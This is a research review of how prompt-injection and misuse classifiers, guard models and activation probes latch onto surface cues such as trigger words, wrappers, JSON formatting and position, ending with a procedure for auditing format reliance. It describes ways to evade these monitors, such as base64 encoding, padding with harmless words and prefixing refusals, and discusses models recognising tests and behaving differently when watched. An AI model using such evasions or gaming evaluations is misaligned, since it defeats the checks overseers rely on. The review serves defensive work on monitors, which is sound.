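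Rules written by hand can have the same fault. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, their own defence for models that call software tools. CASCADE combines written rules with a measure of similarity to known examples, and can also consult a language model in one configuration. A component meant to inspect replies had been running on the first 100 characters of each request. Without the language model, this component caused all 23 outright denials of harmless requests. Twenty of those requests contained a word such as "password" or "token", including a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

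Newer detectors don't all err in the same direction. PromptGuard 2 wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in Fomin's collection but caught only 36.7% of direct harmful requests. Its developers built it to detect injections and jailbreaks rather than harmful questions asked plainly. Language models with built-in defences can have problems similar to those of separate classifiers. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that agents trained to resist attacks rejected 25% to 71% of harmless content while missing 73% to 86% of attacks that avoided the usual cues.

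These experiments mostly tested the vocabulary of attacks, such as "ignore" and "password", which doesn't specify the form of an answer. They are therefore only indirect evidence about output-format instructions. But they show that one or two words can determine a classifier's decision, so "return only JSON" could plausibly do the same.

### Questions, commands and templates

Sentence patterns are more relevant, because an output-format instruction is itself a command. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al., 2025) ranked the words in the training data of the guard model WildGuard by local mutual information. The five entries most strongly associated with harmless requests were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can", while words such as "Write", "Generate" and "Create" were associated with harmful ones. It then compared WildGuard's results on six test sets with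 the share of words in each set's harmless prompts that came from the harmless list. In the training data, that share was 33.0%.

| Test set | Words from the harmless list, in harmless prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 29.4% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
| ORBench | 14.6% | 39.9% | 99.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% |
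| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 68.8% | 99.0% |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, was highest on the two test sets whose word frequencies were most like the training data's and much lower on the other four, as Tasawong and colleagues expected. But among those four, precision rose as the share of familiar words fell, so word frequencies can't fully explain the differences. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a test set contains.

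False positive rates avoid that problem, and they can be calculated from the published figures for two of the sets. WildGuard wrongly flagged about 1% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 45% of JailbreakBench's. JailbreakBench's harmless prompts are commands on the same topics as its harmful ones, so they may be harder to classify. Other guards' rates also rose, but by less, from about 3% to 18% for Llama Guard 3 and from about 15% to 26% for NemoGuard. WildGuard's much larger increase suggests that its training data contributed.

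WildGuard also appears not to depend entirely on these words. XSTest's harmful prompts contain even more words from the harmless list (36.2%) than its harmless prompts do, and WildGuard still caught 91.5% of them. A guard that mainly separated questions from commands would have missed most of them.

Tasawong and colleagues tested the words directly by adding up to 100 from the harmless list to the end of each of 683 harmful requests. WildGuard then missed 20 requests and NemoGuard missed 135. Based on each guard's recall on the same benchmark, they would have missed about 5 and 40 without the extra words. Normal requests don't contain a string of 100 disconnected words, and even this addition changed few of WildGuard's verdicts.

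To try to remove the effect of individual words, they shuffled the words of each request, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys most of the meaning, and subtracted part of the shuffled text's score from the original score. At full strength, the correction for words associated with harm raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%, which shows that the words were also useful.

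To separate a sentence's frame from its content, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in requests with harmless ones and keep the rest, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful requests labelled only 8% to 37% of the edited texts harmless, but 83% to 100% after GPT-4o paraphrased those texts to change the frame. The researchers concluded that probes mainly learn instructional patterns and trigger words.

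The first result shows that a harmful topic was not necessary for a flag, but content still had some effect. One probe flagged 99% of the AdvBench requests and about 76% of the versions in which the harmful words had been replaced. The training data also contained no harmless requests with AdvBench's sentence patterns, so training did not discourage the probes from relying on those patterns.

The edited texts were often odd as well. GPT-4o had instructions to use words that resembled the originals, and one example changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes". The paraphrasing step then required text that flowed naturally, which removed this oddness along with the frame. Paraphrasing may also have made the texts more like Alpaca, the harmless training set, because an OpenAI model wrote that too.

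A larger gap in the argument is that Wang and colleagues paraphrased only harmless text. Their probes had already labelled most harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets as harmless, so they may label almost anything unfamiliar that way. If so, they would score 100% in this test. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests would have shown whether the probes could still detect harm after rewording. The probes were also simple, trained on at most 500 examples from each dataset, and may not represent the systems that companies deploy.

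*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post from the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, reports that specialised systems for screening requests flagged any question inside a jailbreak template, even one about a recipe for hot chocolate. The researchers tested five such products on 990 direct requests, divided equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and on more than 5,000 versions of them rewritten as jailbreaks. Two of the products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the direct harmful requests in some dangerous categories, such as malware. LLM Guard did well on elaborate jailbreaks but caught none of the requests encoded in base64. General-purpose models asked simply to classify each prompt as harmful or benign did better overall.

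Some of these products are designed to detect jailbreaks, so they are correct to flag a jailbreak template around a question about hot chocolate. The error arises when an operator treats that flag as a judgement of harm. The tests date from January and February 2025, and the team could not test the classifiers that large AI companies use internally. Wording also affects general models. When Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge with four different instructions, the model caught between 11% and 93% of hidden prompt injections, and its false positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%.

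The audit of CASCADE measures a wrapper's effect most directly, because it compares the same text with and without one. Two thirds of the 5,000 test records consisted of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers. Four wrappers appeared only around attacks and the fifth only around harmless text, so the wrapper always revealed the label. A rule that looked only for the four attack wrappers caught 72.8% of all attacks with no false alarms, while one of the paper's own rule engines, with 93 patterns, caught 61.1%.

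CASCADE flagged 21.2% of the harmless texts when they stood alone and 3.2% of the same texts in the harmless wrapper. Wrapping the attacks raised the share flagged from 86.0% to 98.0%. That increase was partly justified, because the attack wrappers contained suspicious instructions of their own. The harmless wrapper only stated that a tool had run and then gave the original request, so the drop in false alarms is good evidence that CASCADE reacted to form. The wrapper also filled most of the 100 characters that the misplaced component read, but this explained only 22 of the 139 false alarms that the wrapper removed.

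Unlike a guard model, CASCADE learns little from labelled examples, although it was tuned on the same records. The audit included no harmless texts in an attack wrapper and no attacks in the harmless wrapper, so it did not vary form and label independently, as a factorial test would.

The wrapper results bear on output-format instructions more closely than the results for single words, since a developer's prompt template is also a fixed text around changing content. The findings about commands matter too. Prompts from software consist largely of commands, so a guard that treats commands as slightly more suspicious than questions would affect developers even if it ignored the word "JSON". (Guards that read replies may have shortcuts of their own, such as the refusal cue that *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes.)

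### Length and position

Length is the cue with the least direct evidence. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read a random sample of eight of the 143 records labelled harmless that CASCADE flagged but its separate rule engine had passed. Four were ordinary requests, including one for a company's customer-service number and one about repairing a cracked pipe. Another was a real attack mislabelled as harmless, so CASCADE was right to flag it. The researchers suspect that the system's similarity measure reacts to surface properties of short questions. Eight records are too few to establish this, and the sample does not separate the effect of length from that of question form.

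The position of a cue also affects some classifiers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) placed the decisive part of a request at different points among harmless filler. Several guard models that read text from left to right became much less accurate when the decisive part came early in a long text. The accuracy of LLaDA-Guard, a new guard based on a diffusion language model, changed little. The paper also revealed XSTest prompts to the guards in steps of 10%. The left-to-right guards' scores often jumped when a suspicious fragment appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's score changed more gradually. A jump isn't necessarily a mistake, since one word can change what a request means. But a guard that reacts sharply to short fragments is more likely to rely on a format shortcut than one that weighs the whole text.

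In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues found that language models trained to resist prompt attacks rejected harmless content much more often when it came later in the prompt. They attribute this to narrow correlations in the training data.

Position could matter for output-format instructions because users and developers often put them at the end of a prompt. The probes in Wang's and Fomin's main experiments read a single activation at the end of the user's message, which would come just after such an instruction. That activation also reflects the earlier text, so the instruction would not necessarily dominate it. Fomin found that reading the activation four tokens later, after the markers that introduce the model's reply, raised accuracy on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0% and lowered it on a set of email attacks from 71.4% to 29.1%. Results for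 a probe that reads only the last token may therefore not apply to one that averages over the whole request.

### Attacks in the form of JSON, CSV and email

Two of the studies contain evidence about the format of the input, rather than about output-format instructions. In the first, Fomin's probe made errors on only 0.8% of ordinary emails from Enron when Enron was in the training data, but wrongly flagged 17.4% of them when it was left out. The remaining training data included about 10,000 attacks laid out as emails, with a subject and a body, and far fewer harmless emails. The probe may have learned to treat this layout as a sign of an attack, although Fomin did not test this by changing the layout.

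Training data can't be the only reason classifiers flag emails as suspicious, however. One version of Fomin's language-model judge, told to act as a security analyst, flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in another dataset without having been trained on any of these collections.

Li and Liu noticed that their training data contained few attacks in certain formats, such as CSV files. They had a language model write 435 more attacks in 17 formats, including JSON, code, tables and email, and added them without adding matching harmless examples. As a result, the detector caught 76.0% of attacks, up from 70.2%, and passed slightly more ordinary harmless prompts. But it passed only 64.3% of the harmless sentences with trigger words, down from 75.2%.

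The new examples made up less than 3% of the attacks in the training data, so a small one-sided addition seems to have greatly affected false alarms. Adding malware prompts full of format instructions only to the harmful class could have a similar effect. However, the trigger-word sentences were mostly ordinary prose, so the detector's lower score on them doesn't show that it had learned to associate JSON or CSV with attacks. Li and Liu would have needed harmless prompts in the same 17 formats to test that.

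## Experiments that vary format separately from the label

A drop in accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset doesn't show which cue a classifier relied on. The new dataset usually differs from the training data in format, subject, length, sentence type and kind of attack, and any of these could have caused the drop.

An experiment that includes every combination of format and label removes much of this ambiguity. If a classifier is trained only on harmful requests that ask for JSON and harmless requests that don't, a rule based on harm and a rule based on JSON would give the same verdict on every training example, and on any test set built the same way. The two rules disagree only on the missing combinations, which are harmful requests that don't ask for JSON and harmless requests that do.

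| Request | Verdict of a rule that looks for harm | Verdict of a rule that looks for JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, asks for JSON | Flag | Flag |
| Harmless, doesn't ask for JSON | Pass | Pass |
| Harmful, doesn't ask for JSON | Flag | Pass |
| Harmless, asks for JSON | Pass | Flag |

Researchers can create the missing combinations of format and label by editing existing requests, which keeps the subject the same. Two experiments from 2026 did something similar with probes, though neither probe was a misuse classifier.

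### Recognising a test by its format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a language model recognises that someone is testing it. This matters because a model that recognises tests could behave well during them and misbehave in real use. Researchers usually train these probes on activations from benchmark questions, labelled "evaluation", and from users' chat messages, labelled "deployment". Benchmark questions often have a fixed layout that users rarely type, such as a question followed by four lettered options, so format nearly determines the label.

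Devbunova assembled all four combinations.

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test knowledge, science and maths | Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | First lines of conversations in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about dialogue | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats |

A language model, DeepSeek-V3, first sorted the chat messages by the kind of reasoning they needed, then rewrote only those that could sensibly become a multiple-choice question or a word problem.

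Length could also have been a clue, since the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the chat messages 113. Devbunova divided the range of lengths into 30 bins and drew equal numbers of chat messages and benchmark questions from each bin, which left 1,076 of each. The matching covered only these two groups, so the MuTual lines remained shorter and the rewritten messages slightly longer.

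While rewriting the messages, DeepSeek-V3 also accidentally added a clue by sometimes filling in an answer that a benchmark question would leave blank. With those answers present, the usual kind of probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten messages as "evaluation". After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94% to 95%, so they had masked part of the effect.

Devbunova trained two linear probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the usual probe, using only benchmark questions and chat messages, and a second probe, using all four groups. The table shows the share of each group that each probe classified as "evaluation".

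| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Chat messages | Chat messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual two groups | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The usual probe was almost perfect on the two groups it was trained on but nearly always wrong on the other two, with similar results at every layer reported. DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote the chat messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure, and the probe classified almost none of these as "evaluation". The probe was therefore responding to the benchmark layout, not to the formal tone or to rewriting by a language model.

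The probe was arguably partly right. A user's question rewritten with four lettered options looks like an exam question to a person too, and the rewriting removes most signs that it came from a real user. Adding "Return only JSON" changes a request much less, so a similar test of a misuse classifier with that instruction would be easier to interpret.

### What the second probe may have learned

Training on all four groups cut the error on rewritten messages from 94.5% to 7.2%, but the second probe may have learned to recognise sources instead of evaluations. Every free-form evaluation prompt came from MuTual, and DeepSeek-V3 had written every deployment prompt in benchmark format. A probe that recognised MuTual's dialogue and DeepSeek-V3's style could classify nearly all the test prompts correctly, because they were a random fifth of the same collection. The opening line of a conversation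 contains little to suggest that it comes from a test, so a score of 100% on MuTual is suspiciously high. The probe may also have relied on how short those lines are.

Another of Devbunova's results supports the same explanation. Both probes labelled 0% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts "evaluation", even though these benchmarks exist to test models. A probe that had learned a general idea of evaluation would presumably have labelled some of them correctly, although a bare harmful request also shows few signs of being a test. Devbunova could have separated the two explanations by training without MuTual and testing on conversational prompts from another benchmark. This question doesn't affect the finding that the usual probe failed, because that probe wasn't trained on MuTual or the rewritten messages.

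Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's prompts to test open language models. They had each model judge whether a text came from an evaluation, and did not train a probe. The best of 37 models had an AUROC of 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts, and the best on Devbunova's prompts had 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508 on Devbunova's prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, leaving both at about chance. Both models scored above 0.9 on evaluation prompts in benchmark format but near zero on deployment prompts in the same format, so reliance on format is not limited to linear probes.

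Nayan and colleagues also applied probes trained on other data to these prompts, using ten Gemma models. At the best layer of each model, the AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75, but the average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. The best layer was the one that scored highest on these same prompts, so the higher figures are optimistic. Some signal may remain when format no longer predicts the label, but it seems weak.

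### Harmless copies of an attack

The second experiment is closer to misuse detection. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes that monitor an agent while it reads emails, files and web pages for its user. A probe should raise an alarm when the agent has just read instructions that an attacker planted in them. The researchers collected about 23,000 runs from each of six open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications.

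Such probes usually learn only from attacked conversations. The positive examples are the moments just after the agent reads the planted text, and the negative examples are all other moments. The two groups differ in timing and in how much text the agent has just read, so a probe can separate them without detecting the attack.

To find out how much these differences reveal, Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers. Four described the position in the conversation, namely the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message was a tool output. The other three were the lengths of the prompt, the newest tool output, and all tool outputs combined. The classifier had no information about what the text said, but its AUROC was still 0.96 to 0.98 in applications seen in training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The ordinary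 probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, so the usual evaluation barely distinguished them from a classifier that used only position and length.

Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with other texts at the same moment of the same task. Each attack was a block of text in which someone posing as the user asks the model to do something else first. A "clean twin" is the same moment with no planted text. A "look-alike" is the attacker's block with a harmless notice inside, for example that a meeting has moved to Friday. Against clean twins, the AUROC of the classifier with seven numbers fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. It stayed above 0.5 probably because planted text makes a tool output longer.

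The remedy was to add clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as matched negatives. For each kind of text, the table shows the share that the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5, as a median across the six models.

| Text | Ordinary probe, familiar applications | With matched negatives, familiar applications | Ordinary probe, new applications | With matched negatives, new applications |
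|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without its formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The probe with matched negatives should flag only the last row. It did much better than the ordinary probe on all the harmless texts, including instructions that neither probe had seen in training, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

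The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the new examples, because Kale and Vishwanath also changed how they fitted the probe. With the new method and the old data, the probe flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications. The new examples account for the remaining improvement, to 17% and 11%. All three versions had an AUROC near 1.00 on the usual evaluation, so it could not detect these improvements.

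Whether a look-alike should be flagged is debatable. Legitimate files rarely contain a message from "the user" to the model, so such a message is some evidence of an attack even when its content is harmless, and an operator might want a second check. This argument doesn't justify flagging clean twins, because they contain nothing from the attacker.

### Which examples removed which shortcut

Kale and Vishwanath also added each kind of example separately, keeping the fitting method and layer constant. The first two columns of results below are for familiar applications, and the last is for new ones.

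| Examples added to the usual data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Attacks without formatting flagged, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 96% | 87% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 76% |
| As many clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 83% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 60% |
| Attacks without formatting | 64% | 96% | 89% |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 56% |
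| All of these kinds | 17% | 11% | 58% |

Adding clean twins mostly removed the position shortcut. These are harmless examples at the same positions as attacks, so position alone no longer predicts the label. Adding the same number of clean examples from other positions helped much less. As in Dixon and colleagues' work on toxic comments, the benefit depended on which examples the researchers added, not just how many.

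Look-alikes removed the shortcut based on the attacker's formatting, while clean twins barely affected it. Look-alikes also reduced the alarms on clean twins, but only to 37%. Attacks without formatting changed little, presumably because they show that an attack doesn't need the block but not that a harmless text can have it.

The improvement carried over only partly to other formats. All the look-alikes in training used one attack template. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other templates, one of which begins with "TODO", the probe trained with matched negatives flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% in its training template. A probe fitted the same way on the usual data flagged 92% of the notices in those two templates. A developer who adds harmless requests for JSON to the training data might similarly find that the classifier still reacts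 to requests for CSV.

The remedy works without access to a model's activations. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple text filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output. In familiar applications, the new examples reduced the share of look-alikes the filter flagged from 81% to 4%, and the share of attacks without formatting it flagged from 92% to 85%.

### The cost in new applications

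In new applications, the probe with matched negatives flagged only 58% of attacks without formatting, compared with 95% for the ordinary probe. Look-alikes seem to account for most of the loss, since adding them alone lowered the figure from 87% to 60%. The probe's scores were lower overall in new applications, so more attacks fell below 0.5. But it ranked these attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the ordinary probe did, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. A lower threshold would therefore catch some of the missed attacks but cause more false alarms.

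The threshold also affects which probe looks better on attacks that fooled the agent. Kale and Vishwanath tried two ways to set the threshold without using attacks from the test data.

| Threshold | Applications | Successful attacks flagged by the ordinary probe | With matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications | Familiar | 79% | 95% |
| The same | New | 80% | 82% |
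| Flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the application being tested | Familiar | 86% | 94% |
| The same | New | 87% | 74% |

The ordinary probe does better in the last row. A threshold this strict is above the scores of most clean twins, so it already prevents most of the false alarms that matched negatives would remove. An operator who sets a strict threshold on each application's own traffic may therefore gain little from matched negatives and lose some recall. Matched negatives become the better choice if that traffic contains many harmless instructions. The researchers estimate that if half of all normal outputs contained such instructions, the ordinary probe would send 81,000 of every million outputs to a second check, while the probe trained with matched negatives would send 45,000.

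At the default threshold of 0.5, matched negatives greatly reduce the number of tool outputs sent to a second check. Kale and Vishwanath assumed that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack and that each second check takes one second. In familiar applications, the ordinary probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs to a second check, which would take about 88 hours. The probe with matched negatives would send 74,000, which would take about 21 hours.

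The effect also varied widely between models, which the medians don't show. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins in new applications, matched negatives raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 82% for Gemma 4, but lowered it by four or five points for two Nemotron models. All the results come from one simulated benchmark, which reuses one attacker's account in each application, so in familiar applications a probe may partly have learned to recognise the account number. The researchers also didn't test the probe against attackers who try to evade it.

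### How far the results apply to misuse classifiers

In both experiments, the probes relied on format when it predicted the label in training, and the usual test did not reveal this. Examples that broke the link between format and label greatly reduced the errors, though mostly for the formats and sources they covered. These results do not depend on what the label means, so developers of misuse classifiers should expect the same pattern.

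The effect in misuse classifiers may be very different in size from the effect in these two experiments. The experiments used the labels "evaluation" and "planted instruction" rather than "harmful", and a harmful request often names its subject openly, which gives a classifier a strong alternative to format. Most of the classifiers in the experiments were linear probes, while developers of guard models fine-tune a whole language model. The experiments also varied the form of the input, using a multiple-choice layout, a block of text, or a position in a conversation. An output-format instruction is usually much shorter and is part of the user's request.

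Tests of guard models address the difference in architecture. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested eleven guards that approve or block an agent's next action. They used a program to rewrite each proposed action from JSON into a Python call or a shell command (a typed instruction to an operating system). The program then converted the result back to confirm that the action, and therefore its correct label, had not changed. As a control for random variation, they also measured how often a guard changed its verdict when they added only blank space. The table shows results for 868 harmless actions from AgentDojo.

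| Guard | Type | False positive rate with JSON | Change with a shell command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | Specialised | 16% | +47.1 points |
| AgentDoG | Specialised | 63% | +29.8 points |
| ShieldAgent | Specialised | 40% | +26.8 points |
| TS-Guard | Specialised | 8% | +21.2 points |
| StepGuard | Specialised | 4% | +0.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General-purpose | 8% | +2.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General-purpose | 1% | 0.0 points |

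TS-Guard gives the clearest evidence of a problem because it judges single actions, did well on the originals, and was trained on actions written with JSON. Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent are designed to judge whole plans or sequences of actions, and they did badly even on the originals. Shell commands also raised TS-Guard's recall by 6.6 points, but not enough to make up for the false alarms. The Python form raised its false positive rate by only 5.3 points, so a change of format alone doesn't explain the whole effect.

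StepGuard was also trained on JSON, but its outputs hardly changed with the format. Its training data contrast different actions in the same context, which resembles training with matched negatives. Demirkiran and Ernstberger caution that five specialised guards are too few to tell which property made the difference. General-purpose models were mostly stable, although one small model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, became more permissive on a second benchmark.

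Adding a single sentence can also greatly change a guard model's verdicts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* found 10,651 refusals among the replies to harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data, all labeled "harmless". The researchers then put "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" in front of replies that remained harmful. WildGuard's verdict changed to "harmless" on 37.7% of all the harmful replies, which was more than half of those it had originally caught. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, together changed the verdict on only 0.7%. Refusals had hardly more effect than the controls on two guards trained on more varied safe replies. Those guards also differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the comparison between guards is weaker evidence than the experiment with inserted sentences.

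Removing format can also change a detector's verdicts. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested PIGuard, which gives the same scores as Li and Liu's InjecGuard detector. When Liu stripped markup such as tables and links from harmless software documentation, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. Removing the field names from tool outputs lowered it from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in the share of attacks caught. But with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard still missed nearly all attacks, catching 2.1% with the field names and 3.0% without them.

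Liu also found that PIGuard did no better on attacks whose wording was in its training data when the surrounding format was new. The training data included 53 of the 62 attacks in one collection, as short prompts. When Liu placed attacks from the collection inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with an attack that was not in it.

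Ordinary rewording has a less consistent effect. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guards on paraphrased replies. At least one paraphrase changed the verdict for fewer than 1% of the replies a guard had confidently rated safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. A small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the original meaning, so some may actually have been less harmful.

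### The missing test of output-format instructions

No published study appears to have measured how adding or removing an output-format instruction changes a guard model's verdicts on harmful and harmless requests. Companies may have run such tests on their own classifiers without publishing the results. It is therefore unknown whether an instruction such as "return only JSON" makes guard models more or less likely to flag a request, or by how much.

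Some examples for a guard called *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) keep the format the same while the label changes. They include an attack type named "Format-Induced Leak", which uses the requested format to extract secrets. In one pair, the malicious request tells a model to print its settings as JSON, and the harmless request is for a list of available features as JSON. Other pairs request a table or a code block. Such pairs can show whether a guard distinguishes the purposes of two requests with the same format, but measuring the effect of the format would also require versions of both requests without it.

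Nayan and colleagues added a demand for JSON to 400 questions that test whether a model can tell if its developers are overseeing it, but their labels were "evaluation" and "deployment". The model had to return only a JSON object with fields for its reasoning and answer. In one table of 25 models, accuracy fell for 12 and rose for 13, with changes between −11.5 and +16.0 percentage points. A second table in the paper gives different figures for the same edit. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, accuracy falls by 4.5 points in one table and rises by 15.8 in the other, so these results can't show whether the demand raises or lowers accuracy.

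The added text also included a statement that the model's reasoning would be evaluated, which is a real clue that the prompt is a test. Even if the figures had been consistent, the experiment could not have separated the effect of that clue from that of the JSON requirement.

Probes on ten Gemma models seemed much less sensitive to the same edit, which changed their AUROC by an average of only +0.021. But Nayan and colleagues added the demand to prompts with both labels, and AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If the demand had raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would not have changed, but a misuse classifier with a fixed threshold would produce more false alarms.

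## How to audit a classifier for reliance on format

A team can test its own classifier for reliance on format with a few hundred requests and a short program. The main step is to score each request with and without an added output-format instruction and compare the results. The harder parts are choosing which instructions to test and ruling out other explanations for a change in score.

One workable procedure has six steps:

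1. Write down the threshold, the instructions to test and the size of effect that would count as a problem. A team that decides these after seeing the results can usually find some comparison that looks good.
2. List candidate cues from the training data, from developers' prompt templates and from past false alarms. The training data contain what the classifier could have learned, and the other two sources contain what users actually send.
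3. Count how often each cue appears with each label, using a measure such as the odds ratio. Training could have rewarded reliance on the cues with the strongest links, so those are worth testing first.
4. Add each cue to requests that lack it and remove it from requests that have it. The subject stays the same, so it can't explain a change in the score.
5. Record the score and the verdict for both versions, separately for harmless and harmful requests. A rise in scores means false alarms in one group and higher recall in the other.
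6. Repeat the test on real traffic, separately for chat, API calls and agents, because the same instruction may have a different effect in each.

The team can use the counts from step 3 to decide which cues to test first, but shouldn't use them to rule any out. A guard model starts as a general language model and may react to a phrase for reasons unrelated to its safety training, so the team should also test the instructions that are most common in live traffic.

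Output-format instructions are easier to test than most features of text because a program can add the same sentence to every request. Auditors should try several wordings and positions, since a classifier that ignores "return only JSON" at the end of a request may react to "Respond with a JSON object and nothing else" at the start. They should also leave out requests that make no sense with the instruction, such as a request for comfort after a bad day, because the classifier may react to the odd combination rather than to the instruction itself.

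Some researchers collect only harmless requests that contain a suspicious cue. *SelfGuard* (2026), which presents a jailbreak detector for text and images, used 218 harmless role-play prompts to represent format cues. The new detector wrongly flagged 6.9% of them, and three others flagged between 8.7% and 34.0%. These figures are useful for comparing detectors, but they don't show how many of the false alarms the role-play caused. Measuring that would require testing the same prompts with the role-play removed.

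### A worked example

Suppose a team takes 400 harmless requests that don't specify a format and runs each through its classifier with and without "return only JSON". The classifier flags 4 requests without the phrase and 28 with it.

| | Flagged with the phrase | Passed with the phrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged without the phrase | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Passed without the phrase | 26 | 370 | 396 |
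| Total | 28 | 372 | 400 |

The false positive rate rises from 1% to 7%. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired verdicts, estimates how easily this could happen by chance. It uses only the requests whose verdict changed. If the phrase had no systematic effect, each of those would be equally likely to change in either direction, like the toss of a coin. Here 26 changed to flagged and 2 changed back. The probability of a split at least that uneven in 28 tosses is

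p = 2 × (1 + 28 + 378) / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million. The three numbers in brackets are the ways to get no, one or two changes in the rarer direction, and the factor of 2 allows for an equally uneven split the other way. A 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 3.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so the effect is clearly real, though its size is uncertain.

The team then does the same with 400 harmful requests. Suppose the classifier flags 320 without the phrase and 328 with it, because adding the phrase causes 18 requests to become flagged and 10 to become unflagged. Recall rises from 80% to 82%, but the p-value is about 0.18, so the rise could easily be due to chance. In this case, the phrase causes many false alarms and helps the classifier catch few additional attacks, if any.

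If recall had risen a lot, the phrase might have worked like a lower threshold. The team could check this by lowering the threshold for the requests without the phrase until the classifier flags 7% of the harmless ones. If recall is then higher than it was with the phrase, the phrase has made the classifier worse at separating harmful from harmless requests. If adding the phrase lowered recall, that would be a security problem, since attackers could add it to avoid detection.

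A probe or guard model normally gives the same score each time it reads the same text. A language model acting as a judge may not, so the team should also run the unedited requests twice and count how many verdicts change.

### Rare false alarms and small samples

Many operators need a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, and 400 requests are far too few to test a classifier at that level. At a rate of 0.1%, the classifier would flag an average of 0.4 of them without the phrase. If the phrase raised the rate sevenfold, to 0.7%, the classifier would flag about 3. McNemar's test would need at least six changed classifications to give a p-value below 0.05, even if all of them changed in the same direction.

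With 4,000 pairs, the team could expect roughly the same counts as in the example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller effect, such as an increase in the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the team would need about 8,000 pairs, even if no request changed from flagged to passed. Even showing with 95% confidence that the rate without the phrase is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless requests with no false alarms.

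Near-copies in a test sample provide less evidence than the same number of independent examples. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) reports that a system for screening human genome-editing plans refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans were independent, the true refusal rate would be at most 1.03%, with 95% confidence. But all 288 came from three templates, and 280 differed only in the name of a gene. The same calculation with three independent units gives an upper limit of 63.2%. An audit of 400 requests from a handful of developer templates has the same problem, so the team should count templates as well as requests.

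The team can detect smaller effects by comparing raw scores than by comparing verdicts. Suppose the phrase raises the log-odds of harm by an average of 0.5 across the 400 harmless pairs, with a standard deviation of 2 between pairs. The standard error of the average is 2/√400, or 0.1, so the effect is five standard errors from zero. The team would detect it even if no request crossed the threshold.

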